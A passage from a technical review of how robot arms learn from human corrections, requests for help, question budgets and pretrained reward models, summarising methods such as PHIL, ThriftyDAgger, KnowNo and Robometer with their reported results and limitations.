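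The policy keeps planning during the takeover, and the operator can still see its plans. PHIL pairs each plan the operator declines to follow, as the rejected example, with the 30 actions the robot carries out from the same moment, as the preferred example. When a plan looks acceptable, the operator lets go, and PHIL leaves that plan out of the rejected set.

Training combines ordinary copying of the original demonstrations with a preference term:

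P(correction preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [ℓ(rejected plan) − ℓ(correction)]))

Here ℓ is the policy's imitation loss, which is low for actions to which the policy already assigns high probability. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with losses in place of rewards. Training raises the probability, which makes corrections more likely relative to the plans they replaced.

Jiang and colleagues tested four tasks on a real arm: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. They gave each method five runs with corrections per condition, then measured success over 25 trials. A diffusion policy averaged 70.3% success with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger, up from 30% before any corrections. A vision-language-action model, tested on three of the tasks, averaged 76.9% with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger, up from about 32%.

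These comparisons change two things at once, because PHIL's operator had the headset and its policy had the preference term, while HG-DAgger had neither. A further experiment separates the two, using the diffusion policy and the fewest demonstrations. The averages over the four tasks are:

| Corrections used for training | Copying only | With the preference term |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs without the headset | 37% | 31% |
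| Five runs with the headset | 40% | 54% |
| Three without and two with | 52% | 12% |

With copying alone, the headset made little difference. The preference term helped only when every correction came from the headset. With mixed corrections, it left the policy below the 16% it averaged before training, and the paper does not explain why. Copying the mixed corrections worked almost as well (52%) as the full method (54%). Each collection mode had only one set of five recorded runs per task, so luck in the recording may account for some of these gaps. Even so, anyone who wants to use the preference term would do well to test it on their own corrections first.

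#### Why late corrections can teach needless recoveries

The clearest benefit of early corrections is that the robot learns fewer bad habits. If someone takes over after the mug has tipped above the laptop, the recording shows the arm stopping, backing up, levelling the mug and setting off again. A policy that copies this recording learns to back up and level the mug in states that may look much like normal carrying, so it may do the same when nothing is wrong.

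Jiang and colleagues counted such needless recoveries in 120 successful runs for each way of collecting corrections, all with copied corrections. Policies trained on late corrections made 214, nearly two per run, while those trained on early corrections made 21. Needless recoveries became less frequent as corrections made up a smaller share of the training data. On the lemon task, for example, policies trained on late corrections made 24 in ten runs when that share was 23%, and 10 when it was 6%.

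A person beside a robot arm can't easily anticipate it suddenly reversing with a full mug, so these reversals matter more near people than one would judge from the success rates. But a robot trained without examples of recovery may be unable to recover from a real mistake. That could be one reason copying did best with a mixture of early and late corrections.

#### Spreading one takeover over several predicted states

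If the robot can predict where its current action leads, it can use a correction to learn what to do in states it hasn't reached yet. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show the person a prediction of the robot's next ten steps, about one second. When the person steps in, the method records the person's action as better than the robot's, both in the current state and in each of the next few predicted states.

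In the mug example, the arm is heading straight for the laptop and the person steers it left. The robot learns that going left is better than going straight, both here and at the next four points on its predicted path. Using more points would cover more of the dangerous stretch, but the correction might be wrong at the later ones. By the eighth point, for example, the arm might need to turn right again to avoid the person's elbow. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on the learned policy's shortfall, with one term for risky states missing from the training data and another for corrections that no longer fit. In simulated driving, success was highest with four predicted states.

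With a real person supervising the simulated car, the method succeeded on 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, while the best alternative reached 46%. Training took 12 minutes, and the person controlled the car for 29% of the steps. *Expert Intervention Learning* reached 1% in the same test. When a computer program replaced the person, the full method reached 81%. Success fell to 42% without the preferences over predicted states, and to 36% when the policy copied the person's action in those states. Training requires both the action the person rejected and the one they chose.

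All these tests were in simulation. The simplest version of the predictor also assumes that other road users stay still. This did little harm over one second of simulated traffic, but it could do more harm when a robot works near people, because a hand reaching for a mug can cross most of a table in that time.

### Reusing what the robot did on its own

Takeovers are usually short, so most of the data from a supervised run shows the robot acting alone. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, found that copying these actions, on the assumption that whatever the person tolerated was good enough, often lowers success. In five simulated tasks where each method collected its own data, copying all of the robot's old actions always led to lower success than learning from corrections alone. When the task was fitting a square nut onto a peg, success fell from 92% to 70%.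 Copying only the actions from successful runs did less damage, but still lowered success in four of the five tasks.

An alternative, SeRA, keeps the old observations and replaces the old actions. Suppose the arm once carried the mug straight towards the laptop, and later corrections taught it to go round. SeRA runs the improved policy on the old camera images to get new actions. It uses a new action only if at least ten later versions of the policy are available and they roughly agree.

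Versions that agree can all make the same mistake, so SeRA treats their answer as the centre of a region of acceptable actions. The region's radius is the distance between the new action and the old one. If the old action moved the mug 5 cm forward and the new one moves it 4 cm forward and 3 cm left, they are about 3.2 cm apart, and training favours any action within 3.2 cm of the new one. On the nut task, success in the version with pre-recorded data fell from 96% to 31% without the agreement check, and to 59% when the policy had to match the new actions almost exactly.

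When a real robot arm had to pick two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for the method it builds on. The older method discards any stretch of 16 actions that the person controlled only in part. Keeping the human portion of those stretches raised the count to 12 without any relabelling. The remaining difference of four trials could easily be chance, although SeRA also did better in simulation. However, the simulated teacher, unlike real people, always gave perfect corrections.

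### Letting the robot practise between takeovers

A robot that only copies can't become much better than the person who corrects it. With *reinforcement learning*, the robot also practises alone and learns from whether each attempt succeeded. Takeovers keep it from wasting hours on hopeless attempts.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied this to a vision-language-action model in π∗0.6 (2025). Its method trains a second network to predict how close the robot is to finishing, and uses the predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The policy learns from all the data with these marks attached, and at run time it is given the "better" mark as an input so that it produces better actions. The company reported that the model could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number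 of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

The π∗0.6 method marks every takeover action as good. That is reasonable for trained operators, but the eight people in the analysis by Teegavarapu and colleagues often gave mediocre corrections. Their method, Q-OIL, treats a takeover as a hint about what to try. The robot gets the ordinary reward for success, plus a small bonus for actions like those in the takeover.

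A simple bonus for each step of a takeover would teach the robot to make mistakes that lead to takeovers. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards, so an action earns credit for what follows it. Suppose success is worth 1, each step of a takeover earns 0.1, and value shrinks by 1% per step. A ten-step takeover would then add about 0.95 to the value of the mistake that caused it, so steering the mug at the laptop would be valued almost as highly as delivering the coffee.

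Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of how good an action a is in state s:

Q_task(s, a) = r + γ × Q_task(next state, next action)

Q_bonus(s, a) = r + b (during a takeover) + γ × Q_task(next state, next action)

The discount γ is 0.99 in the example. The policy follows Q_bonus, so it favours the person's actions. Both estimates take their future value from Q_task, which contains no bonuses, so the mistake before the takeover gets no credit for the bonus that follows. As the robot improves and people step in less often, the policy depends less on the bonus and more on ordinary task success.

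In simulation, the results barely changed when the bonus varied from 0.01 to 0.5. Without the separate estimates, larger bonuses lowered success. Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL learned best and needed the fewest takeovers, while two other reinforcement-learning methods failed to learn within the allotted practice. On a real arm with a single supervisor, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives and required almost 30% less human effort.

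Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two-armed tasks. The improved model put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, while the best alternative never completed the task. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in seven of ten trials, compared with three of ten for the best alternative. That success rate is impressive for such a fiddly task, but it would be poor for pouring hot coffee.

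### How much human time this takes, and where the person stands

The tomato experiment gives a rough idea of how much human time one skill takes. At ten samples a second, its training data amount to about 20 minutes of demonstrations, 10 minutes of takeovers and 32 minutes of the robot acting alone. Someone had to watch those 32 minutes in case the arm needed correcting, so the whole dataset took about an hour of a person's attention. Training then took 14 hours on one graphics processor, so the person wouldn't see the benefit until the next day, whereas a push that changes three weights can improve the robot's path within the same run.

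A person must also be within reach of the arm to push it, whereas a hand controller lets them stand back. A supervisor with a controller watches the robot closely and expects mistakes, unlike someone reading at the table while the robot brings their coffee. The headset shows a 1.5-second preview, but the robot starts each new plan as soon as it arrives, so if a new plan turns sharply towards someone, they may have only a fraction of a second to react.

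The experiments on real arms measured task success, speed and the amount of human control, so a policy could score 100% while carrying the mug over someone's hand every time. For a robot that will work near people, it would be sensible to collect takeovers from a distance with an empty mug until the arm can do the job reliably. A person can then sit at the table and push the arm gently to show how much room they want, with the arm moving slowly and the mug still empty.

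## Deciding when to ask and when to stop asking

Even well-chosen questions take someone's time. An engineer can estimate in advance how many questions a task is likely to need. Once the robot is working, it also needs rules for when to interrupt the person and when to stop asking.

### Estimating the budget

Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the person always picked the clip that their own reward favours, ten comparisons could be enough, because each could halve the number of candidates. If each answer is right only with probability p, it carries at most

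1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Dividing log₂ 1,000 by this limit gives the smallest number of questions that could do the job.

| Share of answers that are right | Most that one answer can carry | Fewest questions | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 10 | under 2 minutes |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 19 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 36 | 6 minutes |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 84 | 14 minutes |
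| 60% | 0.03 bits | 344 | 57 minutes |

If the share of correct answers drops from 90% to 70%, the robot has to ask more than four times as many questions. Making each question easier to answer can therefore save more time than any way of ordering the questions.

A real robot will usually need more questions than these minimums, because the calculation assumes that every question splits the robot's belief evenly and that the person is equally reliable on every pair. As the robot narrows down the candidates, the remaining ones agree about most pairs. The pairs that still separate them tend to be close calls, which people answer less reliably.

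However, the robot only has to find a good way to carry the mug, not the person's exact reward function. In the earlier example with four candidate rewards, route A is best under two and route B is best under the other two. Identifying the reward would take 2 bits, but choosing the route takes only 1. If the 1,000 reward functions led to just eight routes, each equally likely to be the best, the robot would need only 3 bits, which would take at least six questions at 90% reliability, or 26 at 70%. Starting from a demonstration reduces the number further.

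### What theory proves about the number of questions

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, proved a limit on how many comparisons one learning method needs. In their setting, called a contextual dueling bandit, the learner faces a series of situations, picks two options in each, and may ask which one the person prefers. The number of questions grows no faster than

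d² / Δ²

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best option and the next best in any situation. Doubling the number of features can therefore quadruple the number of questions, and so can halving the gap.

The calculation in bits gives the same pattern for close calls. Someone who is right 60% of the time does 10 percentage points better than guessing. If their accuracy drops to 55%, halving that advantage, the minimum number of questions for 1,000 reward functions rises from 344 to about 1,380.

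The formula shows how the number of questions grows, but an engineer can't use it to calculate the number for the mug task. It also fits a robot arm poorly, because the arm can always move the mug a millimetre to one side of the best route. The two routes have almost the same reward, so Δ is close to zero and the limit becomes very large. In practice the robot doesn't need to tell those routes apart, so an engineer could have it choose from a short list of clearly different routes.

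Ji and colleagues designed the method for language models. Their practical version matched a standard training method while using about half as many human preferences. That supports asking selectively, but the reduction could be quite different on a household task.

### Asking for a takeover during the job

With HG-DAgger, the person has to watch the robot constantly to decide when to take over. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, gave that decision to the robot. It requests a takeover when either of two measurements passes a threshold:

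- Novelty is the amount by which several policies, trained on different random samples of the person's data, disagree about what to do next.
- Risk is 1 minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task from its current state, with later success counting for slightly less.

An unfamiliar object on the table might make the situation more novel, while a narrow gap between the laptop and a vase could make it riskier even if the robot has passed through the gap many times.

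The person chooses the share of time steps at which the robot may call them, and the robot sets these thresholds from the states it has visited. With a share of 1% and 1,000 visited states, the risk threshold is the value that only ten of those states exceed. The robot takes control back when its own action would be close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the states it has visited. Because this is stricter than the rule for requesting a takeover, control doesn't keep passing back and forth.

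Switching has a cost of its own, since the person has to stop what they are doing and work out what is happening. Hoque and colleagues write the total burden as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching to the person and back, and I is the number of actions the person takes in each takeover. L is measured in time steps, with one action per step.

In a simulated task, an arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. During successful training runs, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions. SafeDAgger, an older method that asks for help when it predicts that its action will differ from the person's, averaged 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 human actions. If a switch takes L steps, the burdens are 0.88L + 43.6 and 3.89L + 19.8, so ThriftyDAgger is less work only if a switch takes more than about eight steps. At ten steps a second,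 that is 0.8 seconds, and someone reading at the table would need longer than that just to look up. Compared with LazyDAgger, a variant of SafeDAgger designed to switch less often, the break-even point is about 52 steps, or five seconds.

After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy completed the task by itself in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. That number fell to 49 when the researchers removed either novelty or risk. ThriftyDAgger also collected more human actions than the other methods, so some of its lead may come from more data rather than better timing.

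Ten people then supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game between requests. On average, the robots completed 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger. People also found more matching pairs with ThriftyDAgger (33.0 compared with 20.9) and took over from the robots less often (7.9 times compared with 10.0). The study is small, but unlike the others, it measures how much of their own work people get done.

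The request budget applies to each threshold separately, so the total can exceed what the person agreed to. In the ring task, with a target of 1%, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, which could add up to nearly double the target. "Risk" here also means only the risk of not finishing the task. An arm that always delivers the coffee but carries it over someone's hand would have a low risk score, so that score wouldn't trigger a request.

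### Asking only when help is likely to be useful

Interrupting someone is pointless if they can't help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on records of earlier exploration runs to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's help would achieve. It learned to ask mostly when it predicted little progress alone and a lot from a person's help.

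Twenty people supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked the labels it gave to objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one session, a fixed rule alerted them when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for ten seconds.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
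| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest when the robot never asked for help, presumably because people had to keep checking on it. Asking less may not make a robot less demanding unless people can trust it to alert them when something goes wrong. Workload was lowest with the learned requests, although people rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful and didn't trust the robot significantly more.

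Such a rule would be harder to train for the coffee task, because the arm can't tell from what is on the table whether it gave someone enough room. An exploring robot can measure its progress by the ground it has covered, so it can work out afterwards whether someone's help was worth having.

### Conformal requests for help

A rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" works only if the robot's confidence is accurate, and language models are often confident and wrong. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from the model's record on cases where the right answer is known. KnowNo, the system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applies this to robots that plan with a language model:

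1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

To set the threshold, an engineer collects N cases like the ones the robot will meet and marks the correct option in each. The score for a case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

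(N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

where ε is the acceptable error rate. With 19 cases and a 90% target, this is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the threshold, and whenever that happens the correct option is among those the robot keeps.

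If the 18th smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.25. The table shows what it would do with two instructions about the coffee.

| Next step | "Put it beside my laptop" | "Put it to the left of my laptop" |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the laptop | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Right of the laptop | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Behind the laptop | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| On the closed lid | 0.02 | 0.01 |
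| Something else | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Options that pass | 2 | 1 |
| What the robot does | Asks "left or right?" | Puts the mug on the left |

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 19 cases, about one set in ten would leave the true rate below 81%, and one in a hundred would leave it below 70%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling those cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. A manufacturer could spend that long labelling, but few owners would do so for one robot.

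For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores a whole run by the lowest probability assigned to the correct option at any step. The guarantee then covers the entire run, even though each decision affects what the robot sees next.

In one test, a real arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It chose the right plan in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their probabilities passed a set total, needed help at 72% of steps to plan equally well. Conformal prediction therefore required fewer questions, but the person still had to be available in almost every trial. If the model is poor at telling the options apart, the robot can still meet its target, but only by asking more often.

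### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan, so the robot can still fail when carrying it out. In an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%. Ren and colleagues also assume that the language model has an accurate description of the objects and that the person answers correctly.

New cases must also resemble the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is less plausible when decisions come in sequence. Scoring whole runs accounts for how one step affects the next, but it doesn't help if the owner moves house or a child starts using the table.

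Averages can hide errors in the cases that matter most. A robot that is always right about cold objects but right only half the time about hot drinks still meets a 90% target if a fifth of its tasks involve hot drinks. The average also gives equal weight to putting a spoon in the wrong drawer and pouring coffee over someone's arm.

Later systems tackle some of these gaps. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with a robot that understands the request but can't carry it out. The robot draws ten possible courses of action from its policy, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If only one course passes the threshold, the robot takes it. If several options pass, it asks a question, updates the instruction and checks again until only one is left. If only "none of the above"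 passes, it requests a takeover and learns from what the person does. This suits the mug task, because asking which side of the laptop the person prefers doesn't help if all ten courses would spill the coffee.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 cases with a target of 85%, which makes the threshold the 69th smallest score. When a real arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, people controlled it for 6% of steps on average, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under a method that asks when copies of the policy disagree. On a harder task, inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because each spoken question counted as one step however long the person took to answer. The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted results, and the system needs recalibrating every time the policy learns from a takeover.

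*INSIGHT* (2025) generates requests for help from within a vision-language-action model as it runs. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies conformal prediction to finding an object in an image. The robot keeps every region that might contain the object and asks the person about them until it finds the right one.

### Prompts and feedback that people start themselves

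These methods all let the robot choose when to ask. Coroiu and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested whether it matters who starts the exchange. In virtual reality, people sorted crates while a humanoid robot fetched and carried for them, crossing the paths of two other robots. They answered the question of whether the robot had kept enough distance with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group saw the question after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, and the other opened it whenever they liked.

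| | Scheduled prompts (21 people) | Self-started (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share that were positive | 93% | 78% |

The prompts produced more answers, with no clear difference in workload or in the time each answer took. But unprompted answers agreed better with a questionnaire about how safe people had felt. For each one-point rise in the normalised safety score, the odds of a thumbs-up rose by a factor of about 2.9 in the unprompted group and 1.07 in the prompted group. The groups clearly differed, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

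This may be partly because the prompted group rarely complained. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.6 negative answers per person, against 1.2 in the self-started group, so there was little variation to compare with the questionnaire. Coroiu and colleagues point out that each prompt arrived just as the robot finished a job, which may have encouraged a positive answer. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always technically "sufficient".

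Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that self-started feedback was more sensitive to physical threat, measured by how soon the robot would have hit the person if nothing had changed. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval for the difference between the groups includes zero. If a thumbs-up counts as 1, as the averages imply, the estimates also contradict the suggestion, because people in the self-started group were slightly more likely to approve as the threat increased. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that self-started feedback reflects how safe people felt overall, but not that it identifies the robot's most dangerous moments.

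Forty-eight people finished the experiment, and the analysis left out four who gave no feedback. The paper doesn't report which group they were in. If the random split was even, with 24 people in each group, three of them must have been in the prompted group and only one in the self-started group, where staying silent was easiest.

Leaving out the four people who gave no answers makes sense when comparing the quality of answers. But it makes the results less useful for deciding how a robot should collect feedback, because a robot at home can't exclude an owner who never says anything. The four may have been happy with the robot, too busy to respond, or uneasy but unsure what to do about it. If all four had been in the self-started group, its average would fall from 5.2 answers to about 4.5, and 15% of that group would have told the robot nothing. For the mug, it would be sensible to let people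 comment at any time and to prompt them occasionally, preferably just after the arm has passed close to someone rather than when it has delivered the coffee.

### Rules for stopping

Many studies of comparisons fix the number of questions in advance, such as six, ten or 15, so the robot does not have to decide when to stop. A fixed limit protects the person's time but does not depend on what the robot has learned. In *PACT* (2026), some of the methods tested give a language model a daily question budget and the number of questions asked so far, and the model decides whether another question is necessary.

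A more flexible rule is to stop when the best remaining question would take more of the person's time than its information is worth. If the person would spend 30 seconds to give the robot one bit, a ten-second question has to offer at least a third of a bit. This rule can stop too early when the robot is confident about something it has got wrong. In the earlier example of the mug passing near someone's elbow, the question that could have corrected the robot offered only 0.12 bits, so the robot would not ask it. The rule can also stop too late, because the robot may keep refining weights that no longer affect its route.

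To avoid unnecessary refinement, the robot can instead stop asking when the route it plans to take can't be much worse than the best one. It checks this by calculating, for each candidate reward function, how much better the best route would be than the planned one. After the comparison and the push in the earlier example, it would choose route A, which gives the person more room.

| What matters to the person | Belief | Loss from taking route A |
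|---|---|---|
| Mostly distance from the person | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rather more the person | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rather more the laptop | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Mostly distance from the laptop | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The average loss, weighted by belief, is about 0.015, while the worst is 0.44. With a limit of 0.05, a robot that uses the average would stop asking now, and one that uses the worst case would continue. The average is reasonable if a mistake only means a slightly annoying route. If the robot is carrying hot coffee near a person, a better measure would be the worst loss among rewards that still have at least, say, a 5% chance of being right. Here that loss is 0.17, so the robot would ask again.

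Both versions can stop too early because they use only the rewards on the robot's list. None of the four rows includes tilt, so the calculated loss from tilting the mug is zero however much the person would mind. They can also stop too early if the engineer has overestimated how reliable the answers are, because the belief then becomes too concentrated and the calculated loss is too small.

The simplest rule is to stop asking when new answers no longer change what the robot does, for example after two answers in a row leave its planned route unchanged. This can fail if the robot starts out confident and wrong. Say it assigns a 90% probability to the person mattering more than the laptop, when in fact the laptop matters more, and answers are right 70% of the time. One correct answer lowers that probability to 79% and a second lowers it to 62%, but the route changes only after a third lowers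 it to 41%, so the robot would have stopped one answer too soon. It can avoid this by also checking whether the probability is still changing.

The route may also stay the same because the questions never tested it, for example if the laptop was always beside the person. Before it stops asking, the robot can simulate a few tables with the laptop in different places and check whether the remaining candidate rewards lead to different routes on any of them. If they do, asking about those routes would be useful, even though the route on the real table hasn't changed for some time.

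## Using pretrained reward models to save human labels

A robot doesn't need to ask its owner questions that everyone would answer the same way, such as whether the mug has reached the far side of the table. It may be able to get those answers from a reward model trained on other robots' videos. Such a model takes a video and a written instruction and returns a score for each frame or for the whole run. Engineers want it to work on new tasks, whereas the small reward networks discussed earlier learn one task from one person's answers.

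### Progress scores from successful runs

Most robot recordings show successful runs, which can be labelled for progress automatically. If a successful run has T frames, the robot is roughly t/T of the way through the job at frame t. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict that fraction from the instruction and the frames so far. If the instruction belongs to a different video, the target is zero for every frame, so the network must learn to use the instruction.

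A network that trains only on successes can learn that scores always rise. ReWiND therefore creates artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. Suppose a ten-frame recording shows the arm picking up the mug. ReWiND might cut it after frame 7 and add frames 6, 5 and 4, so the targets rise to 0.7 and then fall to 0.4. If the gripper has just closed at frame 7, the reversed part looks like the robot dropping the mug. But rewinding can't produce a spill, because no frame of a successful carry contains spilled coffee.

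On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with these scores raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. In simulation, policies reached 79% success on eight new tasks, about twice the rate with the next best reward model.

The method still needs some demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings, about five for each of 15 to 20 other tasks. With them, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful runs (1 is a perfect match). Without them, the correlation was 0.18, even though the model still had a large collection of other robots' recordings. Leaving out the rewound videos instead lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. During practice, a person also reset the scene and told the robot when it had succeeded. The model mainly replaced frame-by-frame scoring, which few people would have had the patience to do.

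### Asking a vision-language model directly

A general vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text, can score a video without robot training. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) give such a model up to 30 frames and ask what percentage of the task is complete in each, a method known as GVL.

If the frames are in order, the model tends to return steadily rising scores whatever the robot does, so GVL shuffles the frames. It still tells the model which frame came first, because many robot videos make equal sense backwards. For example, putting a mug down looks like picking it up in reverse. Giving the model a few solved examples improves its scores, even when the examples show people doing the task instead of robots.

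Ma and colleagues evaluated GVL on 1,000 recordings from 50 robot datasets using *value-order correlation*, which measures how well a model's scores for the frames of an expert's video match the order of those frames. The metric needs no human labels, but it mostly checks whether scores rise when the task is going well. A model that receives the frames in order could get a perfect result by counting them.

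### Training a vision-language model to give scores

Another approach, Robo-Dopamine, trains a vision-language model on scored robot videos. The version that Tian and colleagues tested takes video from three cameras and a picture of the finished task, so someone has to complete the task once, or at least arrange the objects as they should end up.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to score whole runs from 1 to 5. They made failures out of successful videos by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. On 2,831 examples that people had checked, the larger model's average error was 0.665 points, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, but it had helped to create and check the labels, which may have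 given it an advantage. The newest general models in the comparison date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

Lee and colleagues then had a real arm practise two new tasks, using scores from either a person or a model. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Source of the scores | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
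| Larger RoboReward model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |

The Gemini model made some basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to a run that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to a run that opened it. When the researchers prompted it to describe the first run, its output included a grasp and a pull that hadn't happened.

RoboReward has a more serious limitation for robots near people, because its scoring rules depend only on the final state. An arm that carries coffee over someone's hand and then sets it down neatly should get a 5 under those rules, however accurately the model applies them.

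### Learning from comparisons between runs

It's hard to label progress in a failed run. If a robot arm lifts a mug, drops it and follows it across the table, it's unclear what fraction of the task is complete at frame 40. It's much easier to say that a successful run is better. Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) learns progress fractions from successful runs and also learns to predict which of two runs better follows an instruction. The Bradley-Terry model would base that prediction on the difference between the two runs' separate rewards. Robometer instead produces the comparison and the progress scores as separate outputs of one network, so learning to compare runs improves the scores only indirectly.

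The comparisons require no new human labels. Some pair a success with a recorded failure at the same task, some pair runs of different tasks, and others pair a video with a rewound version of itself. The network receives eight frames from each run, so it can't use a video's length as a clue. The training data contain over a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new runs from three institutions. They scored each model with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the RoboReward models, 0.45 for Robo-Dopamine without its goal picture, and 0.19 for GVL. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.50 means 75%. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so much of its lead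 probably comes from more data.

Removing parts of the training shows what the comparisons and the recorded failures each contributed:

| Training | Correlation of scores with time in successful runs | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Tau doubled while the correlation with time barely changed. A high value-order correlation is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise failure.

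With Robometer's scores, a real arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% using the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, the arm reached 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

Robometer also decided when each attempt had succeeded, so the person only had to reset the scene. This will save little human time until robots can reset scenes by themselves, because someone who is already putting the objects back can easily say whether the attempt worked.

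### Comparing the models with human rankings

Tian and colleagues tested ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine on runs from RoboArena, a project in which people at many sites test robot policies and score each run from 0 to 100. The test covered 723 tasks, with two to six runs each. For every pair of runs with different human scores, the researchers checked whether each model also gave a higher total score to the run that people had scored higher.

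On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the models ordered 72% to 77% of the pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell to the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. On the 47 tool-use tasks, such as erasing a whiteboard, it was only 52% to 62%.

The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figures are less certain. The test treated a pair with human scores of 60 and 61 the same as one with 0 and 100, though two people might well disagree about the first pair. It also used a version of ReWiND with no demonstrations from the test scenes, which Zhang and colleagues had found to work badly. The test did not include RoboReward or Robometer.

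The earlier case in which all three models kept raising their scores as a lid hit a bowl helps explain what goes wrong. The robot was supposed to put the lid on the table, and the lid was closer to its destination after the collision, so a simple measure of progress would have gone up. The same measure would also go up as a robot moved a mug over someone's hand toward its destination.

### Whether reward models need more bad behaviour

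Tian and colleagues argue that reward models overrate such runs because they are trained on too few examples of bad behaviour. Robots fail often enough to supply more, but researchers who train policies by imitation tend to discard the data from failures. Tian and colleagues ask laboratories and companies to keep and share this data, and to simulate failures that are too dangerous to collect.

To test the idea, the researchers showed GVL different kinds of bad examples before it scored new runs. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Adding a score for every frame improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

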